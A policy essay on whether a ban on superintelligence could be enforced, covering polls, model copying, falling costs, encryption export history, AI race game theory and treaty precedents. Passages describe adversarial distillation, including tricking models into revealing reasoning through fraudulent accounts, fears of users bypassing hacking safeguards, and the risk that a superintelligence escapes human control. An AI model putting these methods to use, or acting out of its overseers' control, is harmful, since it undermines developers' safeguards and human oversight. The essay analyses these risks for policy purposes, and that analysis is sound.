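Opinion polls look better for supporters of a ban. CNAS cites a March 2026 poll in which 57 per cent of American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite. In another poll that month, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 7 per cent expected it to increase them.

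The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never to be developed or not to be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent therefore includes people who might accept superintelligence in a few years as well as people who want a permanent ban. Few respondents can have thought much about what they would give up under a ban.

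People can also dislike an industry for years without getting their representatives to act. CNAS cites social media companies, which most Americans have viewed negatively for some time, though the rules governing them have hardly changed.

Local votes are stronger evidence because they have consequences. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, from the news site Political Wire, reports that the industry lost almost all of them. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a voter with those worries may be content if the company builds somewhere else. A campaign against superintelligence needs that voter to care about a data centre a thousand miles away. Local opponents could still become useful allies, because the delays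 and higher costs they cause slow AI development whatever their motive.

### Is demand for today's AI demand for superintelligence?

A ban is more likely to turn ChatGPT users into opponents if it covers the models they already use. Opponents of Sanders and Casar's bill argue that its wording does, and if they are right, it makes sense to count every ChatGPT user as a future opponent, as critics of a ban often do. This makes less sense for a ban that leaves today's models in service. A student who likes having a chatbot check her essays loses nothing on the day such a ban begins, and has no obvious reason to call her senator about a model she has never used.

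In the usage data, however, customers on OpenRouter moved to better models within weeks and paid several times more for the best ones. Customers can create demand for superintelligence without wanting it, just by wanting each model to be a little better than the last. A company that keeps satisfying them may eventually build something much more capable than any of them asked for.

Investors have a more direct interest in future systems. An AI company's share price depends heavily on its expected sales several years from now, so a ban that spared every existing product could still destroy much of the company's value. Users might ignore a narrow ban while shareholders and suppliers spent heavily to defeat it. Supporters of a ban have some reason to think they could win anyway, because the industry's money was least effective in the 2026 elections when voters already distrusted its purpose.

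The timing of a ban affects how many users would side with the industry. If legislators set a limit just above today's best models, people lose only improvements they have not yet seen. If they set the same limit three years later, millions of people may already depend on systems that exceed it, and enforcing the ban would mean switching those systems off. TikTok's 12-hour shutdown suggests that such a ban might not last long.

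## Copying, rediscovery and falling costs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas every new tank requires more steel and labour. The American government could force TikTok offline because a few companies hosted it, but it has no similar control over a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. People who can't get the file can try to imitate the model or rediscover the methods behind it, and both get cheaper over time.

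### Copying the file and copying the ability

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes more hardware, because holding it in memory requires at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is still fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would let people keep undeclared. A set that small could serve only a limited number of users and would need years to train a successor, but it could run a private copy.

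Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they have published the weights.

A rival who can't get the file can try distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to do it. The copier can ask the stronger model to write practice material, trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove errors from a training set, or use it to grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. None of these requires breaking into the developer's computers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank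 memo, reports that the exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Nobody knows how much distillation helps. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the copied data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. It argues instead that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if distillation didn't help. But the campaigns are cheap compared with a training run, so even a small benefit might justify them. IAPS notes that outputs from a stronger model don't always improve a weaker one, and that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of compute.

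By the autumn of 2026, American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers had released little that attracted attention for more than two months. Then, in October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats the release as a counterexample to the theory that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. It is evidence against a claim that strong, but Moonshot could have used answers it collected from American models before the defences improved.

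### How long a lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

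Other tests give longer lags, though all are under a year. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking and other security work at six to seven months in October. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

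Some of the abilities that arrive this way are dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, on security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A ban passed today could not remove that ability from anyone who has kept a copy of the model.

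### What a falling cost does to a ban

The cost of building a model with a given ability also falls, because researchers find better methods and chips improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the halving time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. At eight months, the compute needed falls by about 65 per cent a year, before counting any improvement in chips. The price of using a model has fallen even faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

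Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to build today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five. The authorities would at first have to watch a few very large companies, but after five years they would have to worry about anyone with $4 million, roughly the price of a large house in London.

If the cost falls to a fraction r of its former level each year, an ability that now costs C comes within reach of someone with a budget of B after

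t = ln(C / B) / ln(1 / r)

years. The table applies this to the billion-dollar ability and a group with $10 million to spend.

| Each year the cost falls to | Cost after 3 years | Cost after 5 years | Years until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One tenth** | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 |
| **One third** | $37 million | $4 million | 4.2 |
| **One half** | $125 million | $31 million | 6.6 |
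| **Four fifths** | $512 million | $328 million | 20.6 |

The rate of decline matters far more than the starting price. If the ability cost $3 billion today instead of $1 billion, and its price still fell each year to one third of the previous year's, the group would have to wait only one more year. But if the ability cost $1 billion and a ban slowed the decline so that the price fell each year only to four fifths of the previous year's, the group would have to wait nearly 21 years instead of four.

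Regulators would also have to keep lowering any limit on compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, predicts that as the limit falls, the search for hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to break down. Better hardware would make the search harder still, because the same amount of compute would fit into smaller buildings.

### RAND's model of control

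Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the research institute RAND, turns this into a model of how controls fail. An actor has a reason to acquire a dangerous ability once its value to that actor exceeds its cost. As the cost falls, more actors reach that point, even if their wishes and the government's policy stay the same. The government is willing to let some of them have the ability, but it must stop a growing number of others, and enforcement may eventually require more than it can sustain.

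Sytsma concludes that control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging from the model, these conditions seem to be that the cost keeps falling, that the lower cost attracts many people the government won't tolerate, and that the expense of policing them outgrows the budget. If any of these stopped being true, the government could keep control for much longer.

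As an invented example, suppose that an ability costs $1 billion and that ten organisations, all with permission, would pay for it. Suppose also that the cost falls to a third each year, and that the number of willing buyers triples each time. After three years there are 270 buyers, and after five years 2,430. If the authorities spend $1 million a year policing each unauthorised buyer and have a budget of $500 million, they run out of money during the fourth year. If automation cuts the expense to $100,000 per buyer, the money lasts until the sixth. Making policing ten times cheaper therefore delays the shortfall by about two years. An export control that triples the cost of acquiring the ability delays it by one year, because a year of progress cancels the increase.

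These results assume that demand keeps growing as the cost falls. If most people have no use for the ability at any price, the number of buyers levels off and cheap policing could work indefinitely. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to monitor rises. But he thinks export controls and similar tools can only give governments time, which they should use to control what else a person needs to cause harm with an AI ability. For example, someone with a model that can design a virus still needs a laboratory and DNA.

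Helen Toner makes a similar proposal in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

This approach works best against people who misuse AI. Software companies can fix a flaw before criminals get a model that can find it. It helps much less if, as Yudkowsky fears, nobody could control a superintelligence, because such a system might obtain the laboratory and the DNA for itself. The delay from a ban would then be useful mainly if researchers used it to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

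### How the United States tried to contain encryption

The closest precedent for a ban on something so easy to copy is the American attempt to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the government classed it as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and required exporters to get a licence. In the early 1990s companies could get a licence easily only if their software used weak keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

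In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The authorities investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules covered software on a disk but not printed pages. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

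Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Secrecy had not stopped others from discovering the underlying mathematics either. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the method now called RSA, which the agency kept secret. Four years later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered the same method at MIT, and it became one of the foundations of online security.

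The export rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeal panel sided with Bernstein in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another appeal court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. The Supreme Court never decided whether the government could restrict code despite that protection.

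By this time banks and shops were doing business on the internet and needed encryption that customers could trust. American software companies did not want to sell foreigners a weaker version of their products. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using computers at his institute and elsewhere. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In 1998 it allowed exports of strong encryption to banks, insurers and online merchants, and in January 2000 it let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review.

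Copying allowed encryption software to spread despite US export controls, but commercial interests probably did more to end the controls. PGP reached other countries in 1991, and the government kept its rules for more than eight years afterwards. When it relaxed them, it favoured the industries with the strongest commercial case. The two causes are hard to separate, because the existence of foreign products allowed American companies to argue that they were losing sales to rules that achieved nothing. The court cases added to the pressure.

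The controls did have some effect while they lasted. Large companies such as Microsoft and Netscape obeyed them, so many foreigners used weak encryption because it came with their browser. An AI ban could similarly keep a forbidden model out of ordinary products, even if determined people could still get it. That would fall short of Yudkowsky's standard.

### The 2026 export controls on AI

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than those on physical goods. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that users could bypass the safeguards against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in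 *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the government had previously applied such controls to AI chips but never to a model.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they stayed off for 18 days. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

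Critics saw the reversal as proof that such controls can't last. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai almost certainly began training the model before the order, so the order more likely influenced the advertising than the model's development. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that customers who lose a service without warning look for one that no foreign government can switch off, which makes each such order less effective than the last.

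The order did cut off access to two leading models worldwide with a single letter. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* explains that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the model's abilities have spread. A government could enforce a ban on a hosted model much as it enforced the TikTok ban, and would face the same complaints from users.

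In October 2026, China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. This exemption weakens the controls very little, because export rules can't recall technology that is already public.

### Banning the research

Better methods account for much of the fall in costs, so a ban meant to last for decades has to slow research into new methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research. Scher works at Yudkowsky's institute and starts from its draft treaty.

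He finds that small experiments are almost impossible to detect. He cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty would let people keep twice as many chips undeclared, so one person could make a real advance without breaking any hardware rule.

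Testing an idea at full scale is easier to detect than testing it on a small scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret researcher would therefore need far more chips to find out which ideas matter. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher estimates that making the research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

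Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. He thinks the most useful for finding secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. An AI inspectorate could copy the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Known laboratories could host permanent inspectors, as American nuclear power stations have since 1978, and software could scan their code for forbidden methods. Inspectors could also check every large training run at a declared site for unfamiliar techniques. Someone who had secretly discovered a better method could then use it only on secret chips.

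Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it harder. At present, a hidden project needs experts, who may reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. The treaty would therefore work much better if countries signed it before such models spread. They may not have long, because downloadable models are about three months behind the best public ones.

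These checks would also burden many more people than Yudkowsky's "very small addition" to the law suggests. The list includes monitoring researchers' computers, reviewing their papers before publication, running sting operations and using lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would revive the question that Bernstein's case left open and that the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons has not settled.

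#### Two laboratories and the same field of discovery

A recent case suggests that one laboratory achieves little by keeping a discovery secret. In a joint statement in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

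Neither company's secrecy stopped the other, much as GCHQ's secrecy did not stop the three researchers at MIT. The comparison is imperfect because it is unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weaknesses, and because they have similar models and hire from the same small group of experts. A law that applied to both could have stopped both, so the case is better evidence against relying on a company's discretion or a ban in one country than against a ban that applies everywhere.

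The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies also moved up the date for adopting newer encryption standards themselves to the first half of 2027. This follows Toner's advice on how to use the time before others catch up.

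### Does the first system cost less every year too?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can accept nearly all of this evidence and still object that it concerns imitation. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, open-weight developers follow a leader who has already shown what is possible, and Sytsma's model starts after somebody has demonstrated an ability at the frontier. If no one builds the first superintelligence, other developers will have no system to copy and no proof that one can be built.

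The first system of a new kind also tends to need the most compute. Anton Leicht points out that an existing model's abilities may become very cheap while the next frontier model costs more than the last, as has happened for years. The chips needed to build frontier models are concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. PGP's users needed only a home computer, so the encryption rules had no comparable choke point.

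This reply supports a ban on developing frontier models, but not an attempt to recall models already released. Even under such a ban, a hidden developer could start with Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to help with the research.

The cost of the first superintelligence would not stay fixed either. Researchers looking for cheaper ways to run permitted models might find methods that also make forbidden ones cheaper to train. If a first superintelligence would cost $100 billion today and a secret project could raise $1 billion, the project would again face a hundredfold gap, as in the table. The gap would close in a little over four years if costs fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, or in nearly 21 years if the ban slowed the decline so that they fell only to four fifths. Nobody knows the real starting price, and researchers have measured the decline only for abilities that somebody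 had already achieved.

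## Enforcing a ban between states

Inspectors, prison sentences and rewards for informants can stop a forbidden project if the government wants it stopped, but they are of little use when the government is running it. Police and courts are far stronger than a company that breaks a domestic ban, but only other states can punish a state that breaks a treaty, and they have to decide whether doing so is worth the expense and the danger. International courts can rule against the offender but have no police to enforce the ruling.

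A ban is harder to enforce where the rule of law is weak. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, a treaty that has become domestic law restrains officials to some extent, and an engineer who exposes a secret laboratory has some hope of staying out of prison. Without such courts and newspapers, foreigners have to find the laboratory on their own. The difference is one of degree, because democracies also run secret weapons programmes.

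Governments also want frontier AI for themselves, which was rarely true of the goods they banned as vices. Armies do not need heroin to keep up with those of neighbouring states, but a model that finds flaws in foreign software is valuable to the same state that would have to enforce the ban.

### One race, two sets of beliefs

Whether a government would keep to a ban depends on what it thinks would happen if it won the AI race. A simple game with two states illustrates this. The set-up comes from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, and the numbers are invented.

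Each state either builds a superintelligence or holds back. If neither builds, both score 0. If one state wins the race and keeps control of its system, it scores 10 and its rival scores −10. If the winner loses control, both suffer a catastrophe and score −90. When both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives a state's average score at three levels of risk.

| What the two states do | 2% risk of losing control | 30% risk | 100% risk |
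|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **This state builds alone** | 8 | −20 | −90 |
| **Both build** | −1.8 | −27 | −90 |
| **This state holds back while its rival builds** | −11.6 | −34 | −90 |

If both governments put the risk at 2 per cent, each expects to gain from winning. If its rival holds back, a state scores 8 by building and 0 by holding back. If its rival builds, it scores −1.8 by building and −11.6 by holding back. Building is better whatever the rival does, so both build and score −1.8, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each state gains by breaking it.

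Now suppose both governments believe that any superintelligence would destroy them both. A state that builds one while its rival holds back lowers its score from 0 to −90. If the rival builds one, the state is destroyed whatever it does. Each state therefore does best to hold back as long as the other does, and neither can gain by cheating.

At a risk of 30 per cent, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back. A state would rather hold back if its rival does, since building alone scores −20. But if the rival builds, joining the race scores −27 and staying out scores −34, because a state in the race has a chance of winning safely. The outcome is stable if both states hold back or if both build. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

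The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk passes

p = W / (W + D)

where W is the gain from winning and D is the size of the catastrophe. With these numbers, that is 10 per cent. If the catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, the risk would have to exceed 50 per cent, and if it were 99 times as bad, 1 per cent would be enough.

The same numbers show how much trust a treaty needs. Above the crossover point, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than

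(1 − p)W / (pD)

At a risk of 30 per cent, a state needs to be only 26 per cent sure that its rival is complying to keep its own promise. At 12 per cent, just past the crossover, it needs to be 81 per cent sure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues more generally that checks on a treaty can be far from perfect if the race is dangerous enough. But a state's willingness to keep its promise does not make anyone safe. A government that is 26 per cent sure may sensibly hold back while its rival is probably building, and by Yudkowsky's standard that treaty has failed.

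### Which game governments are playing

Much of the dispute between critics and supporters of a ban is about which column of the table is correct. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Katzke and Futerman, expects states with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over those without it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

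Yudkowsky and Soares answer on the website If Anyone Builds It that the race leads to suicide rather than military dominance, and that leaders who understood this would help enforce a treaty out of fear for their own lives. They accept that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the example above, building alone is worthwhile at a 5 per cent risk, with a score of 5. The two sides therefore largely agree on how a government would act on a given estimate of the risk, but disagree on what that estimate should be.

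*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated AI programme. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one of the countries will certainly develop human-level AI, so it covers the speed of development but not a ban. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also finds that existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

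Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also give states reason not to race. In their view, a superintelligence is worth racing for only if it can overpower a nuclear-armed state. But a system that strong would threaten its owner too if it escaped control, would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. The argument shows that the resulting catastrophe would be very large, but does less to show that it is likely. A government with great confidence in its engineers could accept every step and still race.

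Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a follower to the game. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. When the winner takes everything and the two states are evenly matched, their formulas imply that both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times the benefit, each pauses even if the other doesn't. Between those values, they need to trust each other to pause. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. This complicates a treaty between the United States and China, since the country in front has less to lose from a pause. In this model, a state that pauses still reaches superintelligence safely in the end, so the results suit a delay better than a permanent ban.

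The paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried is thin. It consists mainly of opinion polls, experts' statements, and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Aguirre and a colleague from his institute, which wants a ban, are among the paper's seven authors.

Observers also can't tell which game it is by watching the players. In both games, building is the best reply to a rival who builds, unless catastrophe is certain, so one would see a race either way. The LessWrong post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both run companies that build frontier AI, though both have put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more. A commenter under the post adds that leaders have personal interests as well as national ones. An ageing ruler who hopes that a superintelligence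 will let him live indefinitely may accept risks that his country should not.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Kennedy relied on a secret study that named eight likely newcomers, according to a history in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built a bomb, and South Africa then dismantled its six warheads. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more candidates, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since.

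The centre of the system is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a bargain between two groups of states. Those that had already tested a bomb promised not to help others get one. They also promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. The rest promised not to acquire the bomb and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, and France and China stayed out until 1992. About 190 states now belong to it.

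Inspection was weak at first because states chose what to declare. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had all hidden work from it. About 140 states have since accepted a stricter protocol with wider access. Robichaud finds this encouraging because it shows that weak rules can be strengthened in response to warnings. But the improvement took three decades. Supporters of an AI ban do not think they have that long, so they would need something like the stricter protocol from the start.

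Security guarantees reduced demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed those of its own allies. Middle powers might similarly agree not to build frontier AI in return for protection against others' systems and access to the models a treaty permits, but no one could offer such a guarantee to the United States or China.

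Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments such as North Korea's, though the threat of sanctions probably discouraged others. They could be more effective with AI, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips would need many years to make its own, whereas North Korea could mine uranium at home. Sanctions on a large economy invite retaliation. In 2025 China responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech manufacturers need.

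States have also used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would accept even war as a last resort, cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. But none of these three countries had nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be much harder to believe. Some strategists would instead rely on deterrence without a treaty, with rival states threatening to sabotage or attack each other's AI projects.

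Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these measures, since many governments could have built a bomb and decided not to. The horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped create that norm. AI has had no comparable disaster, and experts disagree about which kinds of AI work are dangerous enough to shun.

The treaty also did little about states that already had nuclear weapons. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 of them aimed at each other. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the leading states carry on and stop everyone else, whereas supporters of a ban need the two strongest competitors to restrain themselves first.

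### Seeing enough, but not too much

Arms control agreements are unusual. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, though rivals could often keep the same balance of power at much lower cost if they all armed less. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove that fear by allowing its rival to carry out inspections.

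One argument is that states refuse arms control deals because inspectors see too much. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. For a deal to hold, the risk of exposure must be high enough to deter cheating, but inspectors must not learn so much that their own side has reason to break the deal and strike. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both conditions.

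Iraq is their clearest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A ruler who fears his own people and foreign plots has more to lose from inspection than an elected leader, so the states that others most want to inspect may be the least able to agree to it.

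Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies could see it, so nobody needed to send inspectors. The same governments failed to agree on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies its forces had. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of all military build-up in the past two centuries. The cases show that this problem with inspection is common, but not how many of the failed deals would have succeeded without it.

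Satellites can see a very large data centre, just as they can see a battleship, so states could probably agree to limit the number of such sites without letting anyone inside. Checking how the sites are used is more like inspecting an aircraft factory. An inspector who wants to know whether the chips are serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model may come close to company secrets and military plans.

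Experts who use this theory disagree about what it implies for AI. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on AI in general to fail but think one on superintelligence has a better chance, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary commercial work and no economy would depend on it yet. They also argue that states could keep military computing out of the data centres that inspectors visit. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and spread across the whole economy. Instead of a universal treaty, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would mark military AI systems, for example with distinct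 hardware, so that others could recognise them.

They disagree partly because Vaynman and Volpe are writing about AI in weapons, while Katzke and Futerman are writing about a single giant project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that their case weakens if developers learn to train such a system on scattered or much smaller clusters. It also weakens if companies approach superintelligence by gradually improving commercial models, because the forbidden work would then look like permitted work until quite late.

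*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with earlier arms control on eight points and rates AI as the harder case on most of them, though these are one writer's ratings. Political conditions can also change quickly. Jane Vaynman argues in her latest book, introduced in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control between enemies possible.

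### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A treaty may change little even after states sign it. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work, for which they sought every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they screened about 24,000 records, found 224 studies and used 82 in their statistical analysis, with evidence on 53 treaties. They converted the results to a common statistical scale so they could compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade volumes.

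Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, according to the review reported in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. The review found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no link with success.

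This evidence seems discouraging for an AI treaty, which would rely heavily on inspection, but it is limited. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. The averages also combine agreements that have little in common. Under a human rights treaty, a government agrees to treat its own citizens better, and other governments lose little if it doesn't. A state that cheated on an AI treaty would frighten its rivals, who would have a strong reason to respond. Treaties may also have effects that studies don't detect. It is hard to measure, for example, how many bombs the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented.

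The findings suggest that inspectors are more likely to be useful if members have agreed in advance what they will do when an inspector finds a violation. Cutting off the cheater's supply of chips is the obvious penalty. Poirier and Hoffman also report signs that treaties are weaker when more countries negotiate them. That favours the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, which the United States and China would lead, over one negotiated by 190 states.

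### How an agreement would end

A government considering signing will also want to know how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets out conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and can lapse. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early.

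The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before the three months ended, withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave its treaty with Russia on missile defences.

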